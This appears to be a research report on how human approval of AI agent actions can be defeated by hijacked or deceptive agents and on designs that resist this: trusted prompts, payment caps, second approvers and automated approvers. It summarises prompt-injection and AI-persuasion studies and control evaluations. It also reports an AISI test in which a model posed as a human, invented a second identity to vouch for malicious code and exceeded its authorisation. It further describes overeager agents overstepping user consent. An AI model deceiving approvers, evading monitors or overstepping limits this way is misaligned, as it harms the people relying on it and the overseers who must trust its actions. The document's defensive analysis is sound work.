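The table gives the share of people who adopted the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so agreeing with the assistant was always a mistake.

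| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Participants trusted the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they learned it had been wrong. This bears on the earlier question of whether an agent's good work makes approvers careless, because if trust is high on the first day, an attacker needn't wait for the agent to build up a record.

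An approver usually gets feedback late, if at all. If the finance manager approves a fraudulent change of bank details, they may find out weeks later, when the real supplier asks where its money is. They may never learn whether a request they refused was genuine. Their work is therefore closer to the rows without feedback. A firm could move it closer to the rows with feedback by promptly telling managers which past requests turned out to be bad.

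Confidence protected people more than suspicion did. Even without feedback, most people who were sure of a correct answer kept it, while nearly everyone who was unsure gave in. The manager who knows that every change of bank details needs a phone call is harder to persuade, provided the rule has no exceptions. If the rule lets the manager skip the call in urgent cases, the agent can argue about whether this case is urgent, which the manager is probably less sure about.

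The third experiment also measured how much it helps the assistant to be able to answer doubts. Half of the participants saw only a single line giving the assistant's answer, and 17% of them adopted it, compared with 42% of those who could talk to the assistant. A short approval prompt resembles the single line, and a prompt with a box for questions resembles the conversation. Letting approvers question the agent aids oversight if the agent is honest, but if a thief controls the agent, every question gives the thief another opportunity to persuade them.

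In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This is some evidence that a thief is more persuasive through an assistant than in person, although the human advisers were other participants, who were less persuasive than a professional fraudster would be.

Participants were bad at judging why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant estimated its error rate fairly well, but thought the errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as the result of deliberate instructions to mislead. This matters for approvers because a manager who thinks the agent made a mistake will correct it and carry on, while one who suspects that an outsider controls it should stop it and call for help.

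The main limit on applying these results to the workplace is that Jones and colleagues barred participants from looking anything up, leaving them only the conversation to go on. A finance manager can phone someone to check a request, so the danger is greatest when the agent persuades them not to. The students also risked nothing by being wrong, and they were solving scientific puzzles, where people have good reason to defer to a fluent AI system.

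### A week of friendly messages

An attacker with lasting control of an assistant could build a relationship with the approver before asking for anything. The best evidence comes from romance-baiting scams, which involve no approver. In these scams, criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection by text message and then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them forced into the job by traffickers. About 87% of the staff did the scripted work of making contact and building trust, which a language model could take over.

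The researchers then had 22 people exchange messages for seven days with two partners. Participants believed both were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model significantly more, and 46% complied with its request at the end, compared with 18% for the human partner. Those rates probably represent ten people and four people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the finding that the model did at least as well as a person is more solid.

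Not much of this applies to an approver. The participants thought they were making a friend, whereas the finance manager knows that the agent is software and has no reason to feel loyal to it. The attacker would also need to control the agent unnoticed for days, which is far harder than getting one message into a mailbox. But the study shows that a model can sustain a false persona over a long series of ordinary conversations. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them because each message looked harmless on its own. A firm that screened its agent's messages one by one would have the same difficulty.

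The labour figures are also relevant to who gets targeted. Patient, personal persuasion has always taken a lot of work, so criminals saved it for victims worth the effort. If a model can do most of that work, they can use it on the finance manager of an ordinary firm. They could also target the firm's AI agent by writing to the accounts mailbox for months as a pleasant and reliable supplier before announcing a change of bank.

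### Authorised push payment fraud

Unlike most people in these experiments, victims of authorised push payment fraud have their own savings to protect. A criminal deceives them into making a bank transfer themselves, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from the real customer. One common form, invoice and mandate fraud, works like the bank-details example, but without the AI agent. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, put British losses from authorised push payment fraud at about £450 million in 2024, across roughly 186,000 cases.

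The parallel with an approver is close. In both cases, the security system works as designed and the right person consents, but the consent is worthless because of what someone told that person. Many of these victims lost sums they could not afford, which answers the objection that people are easily persuaded only when nothing is at stake. But the total doesn't show how often attempts succeed, because nobody counts the people who hung up on the caller.

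Britain has responded by moving most of the cost to the banks. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse victims of this fraud for transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse if the customer was complicit or grossly negligent, but the negligence exception doesn't apply to a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud. Ignoring a warning does not by itself amount to gross negligence, so a reasonably careful person who clicks past one under pressure from a skilled fraudster can still be reimbursed.

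The rules protect consumers, very small businesses and small charities. A firm large enough to employ a finance manager would usually fall outside them and have to absorb the loss or try to recover it. Splitting the loss between the two banks is still an interesting precedent for AI agents, because it gives the bank that holds the thief's account a reason to look for thieves. Neither the agent's developer nor the business that operates it has a comparable duty to a firm whose approver was persuaded to approve a payment.

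British banks also warn customers before many transfers, but we can't tell from national loss figures how well the warnings work. Banks introduced them alongside other measures, such as checking whether the payee's name matches the account, and the figures don't include payments that customers abandoned because of a warning. Fraudsters also tell victims in advance why the warning doesn't apply to them. The customer may then take the warning as a sign that the caller knows what they are talking about.

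Experiments on AI advice suggest that general warnings do little to protect people. Jones and colleagues told every participant that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, yet still recorded the persuasion rates in the table above. In the study by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Herweg, one of the study's three economists, concluded in a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) that being open about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align the advice with customers' interests. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a similar result with more than 2,500 people, whose views on issues such as the death penalty moved in the direction of a writing assistant's bias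 even when researchers had warned them about it.

None of these experiments warned people who were about to make a real payment. A bank can also give a much more specific warning, such as that the name on the account doesn't match. This gives the customer a new fact, whereas a customer told to "be careful" is only being asked to doubt someone they have decided to trust. The source of the warning may also matter. A bank's warning comes from outside the customer's conversation with the fraudster. But if the accounts agent both delivers the firm's warnings and answers questions about them, a thief who controls the agent can explain them away.

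## Approval procedures that withstand a deceptive agent

If a compromised agent can explain away any warning, an approver such as the finance manager should judge an action from evidence the agent did not write. Kodathala and colleagues turn this principle into a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. The second part comes from European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters for a remote payment works only for the amount and payee on the screen.

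Many products fail this test. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks for running agents. They could measure whether an action can change after the approver agrees to it in eight of them, and found that it can in four. Weng (2026) also recounts, in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, how security researchers demonstrated misleading approval dialogs in real coding tools.

In the bank-details example this is not enough, because showing the manager the thief's original letter would remove any distortion by the agent but not the forgery. The evidence must also come from someone other than the person who gains from the approval.

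### Prompts written by trusted software

In most products the agent both proposes an action and describes it. A safer design puts a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, between the agent and the accounts system. This program intercepts and stores the agent's command, works out what the command would do and writes the approval prompt from the command itself. If the manager approves, the program runs the stored command, so the agent cannot substitute another. The manager would see the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers and the size of Friday's payment. The word "checked" would appear only if a log recorded a check.

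*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt of this kind for agents that use a web browser. The card shows the true recipient and amount in a part of the browser that web pages cannot draw on, and flags any detail the user never mentioned. Across 13 attack scenarios and several models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and 0% with the card. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card as without it.

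No people took part, however. The simulated approver refused every request that the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% shows that the defence caught every attack when the approver always heeded the card, which a busy person might not do. The flag would also be less useful to the finance manager, because a supplier's new account number always comes from the supplier's letter, not the manager's instructions. The card would therefore flag genuine changes as well as forged ones.

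Kodathala and colleagues tested whether a trusted prompt still helps when the agent's explanation appears beside it. In their simulations, the agent lied about what it was doing. A simulated approver who compared the prompt with the task let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the prompt and 3% when trusted software wrote it. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, and the trusted prompt alone made no difference. When the researchers kept the trusted prompt and removed the explanation, the share of attacks this approver let through fell from 54% to 5%.

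They also used 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted prompt, whether or not the agent's explanation appeared beside it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained odd-looking placeholder text. Nobody has tested whether people behave more like the models or like the credulous simulated approver. Until then, it seems wise to follow the researchers' advice and hide the agent's explanation in a box that the approver has to open.

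Writing an accurate approval prompt is harder for some actions than others. Weng's prototype, which analyses the commands of coding agents, let through 10.0% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary programs without a warning and marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect. Trusting fewer programs would reduce the misses but produce more prompts. The finance manager's prompts are easier to get right than a programmer's, because accounts software stores a change of bank details as a few labelled fields that another program can easily read.

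A trusted prompt therefore stops a hijacked agent from misdescribing the change, but it does not protect against the forged notice, because it would display the account number the thief supplied.

### Stating the consequence

An exact description of an action can still hide its harm, as with the agent's request to send a file of raw invoice data to an approved auditor. Hossain and colleagues designed their statement of consequences for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and describes in a sentence or two what the action would do given the earlier steps. The approver can open the log entries behind each claim. A trusted monitor supplies the facts by recording the agent's actions and tracking which files the agent made from which others. It never reads the agent's account of its work. The statement doesn't label the request as a violation, which leaves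 the judgement to the approver.

The table gives fuller results from their experiment, in which 80 people made 960 decisions, with 20 people using each of the four interfaces.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
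| Original restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people with the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they had the statement or the full log.

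For the accounts agent, such a statement might read: "Friday's payment would go to an account this firm has never paid. The only evidence for the change is an e-mail that arrived on Tuesday." This would protect against the forged notice better than a bare account number would, because it shows the manager how weak the evidence is. The manager would still have to find out whether the supplier had changed banks.

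The approach also depends on the monitor being accurate. In a separate test without participants, it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken statement from the monitor could itself cause automation bias. Nobody has yet tested whether approvers would notice such a mistake.

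### Confirmation through a separate channel

A separate channel can protect the manager's answer to the agent or question to the supplier. If the manager approves requests by typing "yes" in a chat the agent controls, a hijacked agent might be able to enter that answer itself. The system built by Kodathala and colleagues avoids this by sending a trusted prompt to the approver's phone, which signs the approval with a digital key the agent cannot reach.

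The phone added nothing measurable in their simulations. It gave the same result as a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of an unrelated feature. But none of the simulated attackers controlled the computer's display, which is when a phone would help most. The phone also leaves a signed record that an auditor can verify. A thief who can only send e-mail doesn't control the display, so a firm mainly worried about forged notices has better uses for its money.

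A separate channel protects against a forged notice only if it leads to the supplier. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends confirming an e-mailed transfer request by calling a pre-registered number, so that an attacker would have to compromise two channels at once. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) adds that the person checking must start the call and not use any number or link from the request.

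Such a call stops the forged notice even if the thief sent it from the supplier's real mailbox. If the manager makes the call personally, it also exposes a hijacked agent that falsely claims to have checked. It doesn't stop a dishonest employee at the supplier who answers the phone. Calls also take time, so a flood of requests can still leave some changes unchecked.

The bigger weakness is that a manager can skip the call, perhaps because the agent has given a touching reason to. The approval software can make this harder by hiding the new account number and requiring the manager to type in the one the supplier reads out over the phone. If the thief wrote the notice, the numbers won't match. A manager in a hurry might still copy the number from the notice, but they would have to break procedure deliberately.

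### Evidence from an independent source

Evidence from a different channel can still come from the same source, as when a thief's letter includes a phone number for verifying it. Evidence is independent only if the attacker could not have written or altered it.

Besides the supplier, the bank that holds the new account is a useful source. It can report whether the supplier's name matches the account, although a match doesn't prove that the supplier meant to switch accounts.

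The name check costs almost nothing per request, so the firm could run it on every change, even when the manager has no time to phone. Whether the agent is hijacked or misinformed, the check stops a thief who uses an account in an unrelated name, but not one who has an account in a convincing name. It will also sometimes wrongly flag a genuine supplier that trades under one name and banks under another.

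Independent evidence becomes unreliable if the agent can alter it before the manager sees it. A hijacked agent that copies the bank's answer into the approval prompt can change "no match" to "match", so the answer should go straight from the bank to the software that writes the prompt. Similarly, the firm has to keep suppliers' phone numbers where the agent cannot edit them. This is easy to overlook in the accounts department, where updating supplier records is part of the agent's job.

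### Limits on what an approval can authorise

Every safeguard so far is meant to improve the manager's decision, while a hard limit reduces the damage when that decision is wrong. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes one for shopping agents, in which the user signs a mandate that allows, for example, up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named seller before a set date. Software compares each purchase with the mandate and rejects anything outside it, whatever reasons the agent gives.

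The accounts department could apply the same idea to approvals. When the manager approves a change to a supplier's bank details, payments to the new account could be capped at £2,000 until the supplier confirms that money has arrived. If the manager accepts 40% of forged requests and the typical payment is £50,000, each forged request that reaches the manager costs the firm £20,000 on average. The cap reduces that average to £800, even if the manager's judgement doesn't improve. The cap has to cover the running total as well as each payment. In the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a limit on the total stopped every attempt to get around a per-payment limit.

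Payment limits work against hijacked agents, forged notices and persuasive stories because they don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. However, a thief can still steal any amount up to the limit, and some genuine suppliers have to wait for their money.

Coding tools already have limits of this kind. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send approval requests to a second AI system instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says this changes who reviews a request but doesn't give the agent access to more folders or to the network. Anthropic says Claude Code's automated approver is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to turn off automated approval or run the command personally.

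An "allow similar requests" button weakens a limit on the number of requests, because one approval then covers actions that nobody has seen. In one scenario that Kodathala and colleagues simulated, adding the button raised a careless approver's failure rate from 30% to 70%. Request limits helped only partly, reducing the success rate of approval floods from 100% to 45–60% against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details.

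### When users write the rules

Someone has to set the limits, and users may not be good at it. Yan's August 2026 trial randomly assigned 113 participants to one of three ways of supervising an agent through a simulated day. One group decided on every action, another set standing rules, and the third saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The standing rules covered four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

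The standing rules protected less well than case-by-case approval. In the full sample, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The initial sample of 94 people is the cleaner comparison because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules. In that sample, the rules blocked 25.0 points less (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), although only 16 people had written rules. The overreach came from the simulated agent itself, not from an attacker.

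The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the task required. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so a firm can't rely on its approvers to report that a procedure is weak.

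"Ask" was a reasonable choice for participants, who could not have known what requests would come. "Never" would have blocked no legitimate requests for private data, since all of them turned out to be overreach. A finance department, however, has years of experience with supplier changes and can write a rule that settles each case in advance, such as "no payment to a new account until the supplier has confirmed it by phone". Yan's results are evidence against broad rules that end in another prompt, but they provide little evidence about limits as specific as this one.

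### A second approver

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that two people approve any transaction above a set value, on the grounds that deceiving two people at once is much harder than deceiving one. If each approver misses 40% of forged requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Requiring two approvals also blocks more genuine requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of these, at least one will refuse 19%.

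Two people who read the same prompt are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that 30% of forgeries would fool anyone who sees only the prompt, and that each approver misses one in seven of the rest. Each approver then misses 40% of forgeries, and about 31% get past both, a small improvement for twice the work. Each approver might also assume that the other has checked. This is why *Synthetic Trust Attacks* requires both people to verify the request separately, through their own channels.

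At the accounts department, a second approver would help most against persuasion. A colleague who hasn't spent the morning talking to the agent hasn't heard about the supplier's unpaid staff and can ask whether anyone made the call. A second approver would help least against a convincing forged notice if both people judge it by reading it. The arrangement also doubles the number of prompts that people have to answer, so it makes sense only for large payments and new accounts.

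### Automated approvers

A company can also automate approval. Anthropic built an automated approver for Claude Code after finding that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The approver is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the approver into a bad decision. It also withholds the web pages, files and other material that the agent has read, because planted instructions arrive that way. A separate filter scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, the approver did worse when it could see the explanations and the material.

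The approver first runs a quick check that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever was blocked. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, which the company treats as the false refusal rate. They missed nine of 52 real "overeager" actions (17%), in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what its user authorised. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

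In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. People make a similar mistake when they treat a letter about new bank details as proof that the details have changed.

Tests on other tasks have given very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The system missed 81.0% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the risky actions were file edits that never reach the approver, but the approver also missed 70.3% of the risky actions that did reach it.

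Anthropic has strengthened the approver since then. In the August 2026 study, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6% of the same set, and its performance did not decline over a long session. Those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues chose cases that a careful person might also find hard. An automated approver therefore seems much better than a tired human at catching obvious danger, but far less reliable when the right decision depends on what the user meant.

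OpenAI's version for Codex has similar strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI reports in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that the system denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, and that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

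An approver built like Anthropic's would be of limited use for the bank-details request. It would receive the manager's instruction to keep supplier records up to date, followed by a command that updates one. Because it would never receive the thief's letter, the letter could not influence it, but the approver also could not tell a forged notice from a genuine one. It would tend to block every change or let every change through, depending on how strictly the firm set it up. It would be more useful if a hijacked agent tried something outside its job, such as sending the supplier list to a stranger.

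### How much weight human approval should bear

Some researchers regard human review as a necessary last check. Their best evidence comes from *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that keep notes from earlier tasks and rely on them in later ones. One malicious note could influence such an agent for months. Nguyen and colleagues tried to plant 60 malicious instructions in an agent's notes. Automated filters stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13. The paper concludes that human review "remains indispensable".

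Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, also call permissions indispensable, but consider constant prompts unworkable. They trained a system on the choices of 205 people, and it predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether someone would share a piece of data. Such predictions could spare users many routine questions, but they wouldn't help with a forged notice, because the manager's past preferences contain no information about who wrote it.

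The opposing view relies mainly on hard constraints. Because OpenAI expects some manipulation to succeed, it aims to limit what a manipulated agent can do, and recommends placing the agent under the controls a human employee would face in the same position. On this view, a firm that depends on the finance manager to spot every forgery has only moved the problem from the agent to the manager.

Supporters of constraints can reply that the VerificAgent reviewers had an easy job, because they read a list of notes before the agent used them and the bad notes were openly reckless rules. The reviewers removed all 13 bad notes, but with so small a sample, that result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 21%. Anthropic's testers, who had to catch one dangerous command among routine prompts, usually missed it. Nguyen and colleagues also concede that a busy agent could produce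 thousands of notes a day. Their reviewers needed 8.4 seconds per note even with a software aid, and at that speed 5,000 notes would take nearly 12 hours.

Constraints seem to work well without human involvement, at least in tests. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions automatically, the number of runs with a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

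Defenders of human review can answer that a constraint still permits any harmful action that falls within it. The firm has to allow changes of bank details, because suppliers do change banks, and no rule about amounts or recipients can separate a genuine letter from a fake one. A person also has to set the limits and handle the exceptions. The companies that favour automation still rely on people for some decisions. OpenAI's safeguard for outgoing data sometimes prompts the user to confirm, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

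That answer is a better reason for the manager to phone the supplier than to click "yes". The manager can check with the supplier, which neither the agent nor a spending cap can do. Experiments suggest that an approval should carry very little weight if the manager only reads the agent's reasons and presses "yes". The two positions are also easier to combine than the argument implies. In VerificAgent, the agent could not change the notes once they had been reviewed, so a human decision became a hard constraint. The accounts department could do the same by having its software refuse to pay a new account until the manager has confirmed it with the supplier. If the firm could adopt only one of these safeguards, it should probably choose that one, and a cap on first payments would be a sensible next step.

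## How this differs from tests that treat the model as the adversary

An approval prompt that comes from trusted software would also protect the finance manager if the agent itself, rather than a thief, wanted to divert the money. AI developers and outside evaluators already test for that kind of danger, so a firm might hope that an agent that does well on those tests needs no separate test against outsiders.

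AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance than to test what it can do. In a control evaluation, testers avoid the harder question by assuming that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and measuring whether the safeguards stop it. They make this assumption because, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes an exercise in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model to test the company's monitoring.

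Some of this work concerns settings very different from an accounts department. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, assesses the risk from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

### The two threat models compared

| | Third-party attacker | Misaligned model in a control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the harmful aim | Someone outside the firm, while the agent may be loyal | The model |
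| What they know | What they can find out from outside | What the agent has read, which may include past requests and the answers to them |
| Channels to the approver | Content the agent reads, plus phone calls, letters and other people | The agent's own messages, requests and tools |
| Number of attempts | Many, since failure usually costs little | Few if people recognise a failed attempt as hostile, otherwise many |
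| Coordination across deployments | One person can attack many firms | Copies of the model may behave alike, and sometimes communicate |
| The human | A target who may be tired, rushed or deceived | Often a trusted reviewer whom testers assume to be honest, available and accurate |

How long the danger lasts depends on whether the harmful aim belongs to a third party or to the model. The accounts agent should go back to normal if the firm deletes the thief's message and anything the agent stored from it. A misaligned model would carry its aim into the next task, and other copies might share it.

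A misaligned accounts agent would also know far more than the thief. It might have read years of correspondence with the supplier and seen which requests the manager refused, whereas the thief may not even learn whether the manager said yes.

A thief whose forged notice fails can write to another firm, but if someone catches a model trying to steal, its developer may retrain it or withdraw it everywhere. The risk of retraining or withdrawal limits the model only if people recognise the attempt as hostile, and Jones and colleagues found that their participants were bad at telling deliberate deception from honest mistakes.

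One thief can use the same letter to attack a thousand firms that run copies of the same model. The copies behave alike without any contact because they share the same training, but they may also communicate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

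The role of the human differs most. In a control evaluation, the software often refers doubtful cases to a person, who is an expensive but dependable judge. Claude Code similarly stops the agent and turns to the user if its automated approver refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This is sensible if the user is paying attention, but Anthropic's own testers usually missed the dangerous command, and an outsider who targets the approver is counting on such lapses.

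### Does a control evaluation cover outsiders?

A firm whose safeguards pass a control evaluation doesn't have to test them against outsiders if two premises are true. The first is that a hostile model can do anything an outsider could do through it. The second is that safeguards that hold against a stronger adversary also hold against a weaker one.

This argument is fairly convincing for a hijacked agent. The thief can make the agent misdescribe a payment or leave out a fact, but a hostile model could do both without planted instructions. A control evaluation is a harsher test in one respect, because it does not count the model's resistance to injection as a defense.

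The first premise may be true, but the phrase "through it" leaves out anything an outsider does without the agent. On the morning the approval prompt arrives, the finance manager might also get a phone call from someone claiming to work for the supplier. A forged bank letter might show the new account number, and the supplier might have been in the news that week because of a merger. If the manager still refuses, the thief can try the same thing at other firms. The accounts agent can only read mail and update records, so it could do little of this even if it were hostile.

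This difference can change which safeguards work. Suppose the firm displays the supplier's original letter beside every request. In a control evaluation, a hostile agent invents a change of bank details, the manager sees that there is no letter, and the safeguard passes. But the thief sends a forged letter that matches the request, so displaying it doesn't expose the fraud. The evaluation missed this weakness because the testers didn't forge a letter.

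A hostile model has lasting access and inside knowledge that the thief lacks. Each adversary can do things the other can't, so testing only against outsiders would not help a firm rule out a hostile model.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. Let *O* be the set of attacks open to the outsider and *M* the set open to the model. If every attack in *O* is also in *M*, then:

highest miss rate over *O* ≤ highest miss rate over *M*

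But testers only find the highest miss rate among the attacks they try, and those playing a hostile insider will probably concentrate on what an insider can do. They could report a low miss rate without ever having tried a forged letter, even if the rules allowed it.

How reliable a safeguard must be also depends on how many attempts the adversary gets. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts. If the developer withdraws a model the first time anyone catches it, a hostile model that makes one attempt at a time has a 1% chance of getting any bad action through. A thief who writes to a thousand firms that use the same safeguard can expect about ten successes. The 1% figure may be too low, because many copies of the model might act before anyone reacts.

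Finally, a control evaluation in which the reviewer is always right doesn't test the approver. It may show that the right requests reach the finance manager, but the outsider's attack begins once the manager has a request to review.

Defenders of a single test can reply that testers could use the outsider's channels too. They would play a hostile model that can also telephone the manager and forge documents. This adversary could do everything the thief can, so the first premise would no longer be a problem. But the testers would still have to try the outsider's attacks and include a real approver.

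This seems right in principle, but the results of a combined test can be hard to act on. If the safeguards fail against a hostile model helped by an outsider on the phone, the firm doesn't know whether they would fail against either one alone. It might pay for protection against collusion that nobody has observed, or dismiss the result as far-fetched and overlook the ordinary fraud that was part of the test. Testers could avoid this by also running the outsider's attacks on an agent that isn't hostile and reporting those results separately.

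### A software maintainer and two fake identities

An approver can face the same kind of pressure when there is no outside attacker. In the July 2026 test, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. It found that in ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

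In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account. The task instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and the model first tried permitted approaches. After those failed, it proposed the code change and e-mailed the maintainers while posing as a human contributor. When an outside developer warned the maintainers that the model's code was malicious, it created another identity to vouch for the change. It was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its computing allowance.

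The maintainers therefore saw a contributor propose a plausible change and a second person agree. That agreement was circular evidence, while the developer's warning was independent because the developer had run the code in an isolated environment. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

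The maintainer's success is only weak evidence that a finance manager would do as well. The maintainer was dealing with strangers, while the manager would be dealing with an assistant they had worked with for months.

The incident also complicates the distinction between the two threat models, because what AISI saw as a model misbehaving in its own test was, for the maintainers, an attack by an outsider that included an attempt to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools. A model with open internet access can use many of the same channels as an outsider, so the first premise of the coverage argument is more plausible for it than for the accounts agent.

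### Strong safeguards or a weak adversary

The second premise concerns safeguards, but a developer can also judge a model to be low-risk because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both kinds of reason. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect, and that if they did, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The measures it discusses include isolated environments, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that block actions.

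In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to those safeguards and to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

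The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

METR's judgement concerns catastrophic harm, not invoice fraud, but it shows a weakness in the coverage argument. If a hostile model would fail because it plans badly or loses track of its story, its failure is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a professional fraudster who does neither. Only the part of the result that comes from the safeguards applies to outsiders, and METR trusted that part less.

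### Blocking the action whatever its cause

Claude Code's automated approver, as Anthropic designed it, responds the same way whether the model is the adversary or an outsider has hijacked it. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and writes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action." The agent may be overeager, for example when it uses a password it happened to find, or it may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared system for a test copy. An outsider may also hijack it, or the model may be misaligned, though Anthropic said when it described the system that it had not seen misalignment in practice.

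This position is attractive because nobody has to work out the agent's motives before stopping it. Anthropic tuned the approver to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, since it had real examples of both, but blocking a database deletion protects the database regardless of who wanted it deleted. After the July incident, AISI (2026) similarly argued that its own test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

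The position depends on recognising a bad action without knowing what led to it. That is possible when an agent deletes a database, but not when it changes a supplier's bank details in response to a forged request. Anthropic's list also has no obvious place for the misinformed agent. An honest mistake comes closest, but this agent's mistake is about the supplier rather than about what updating a record does.

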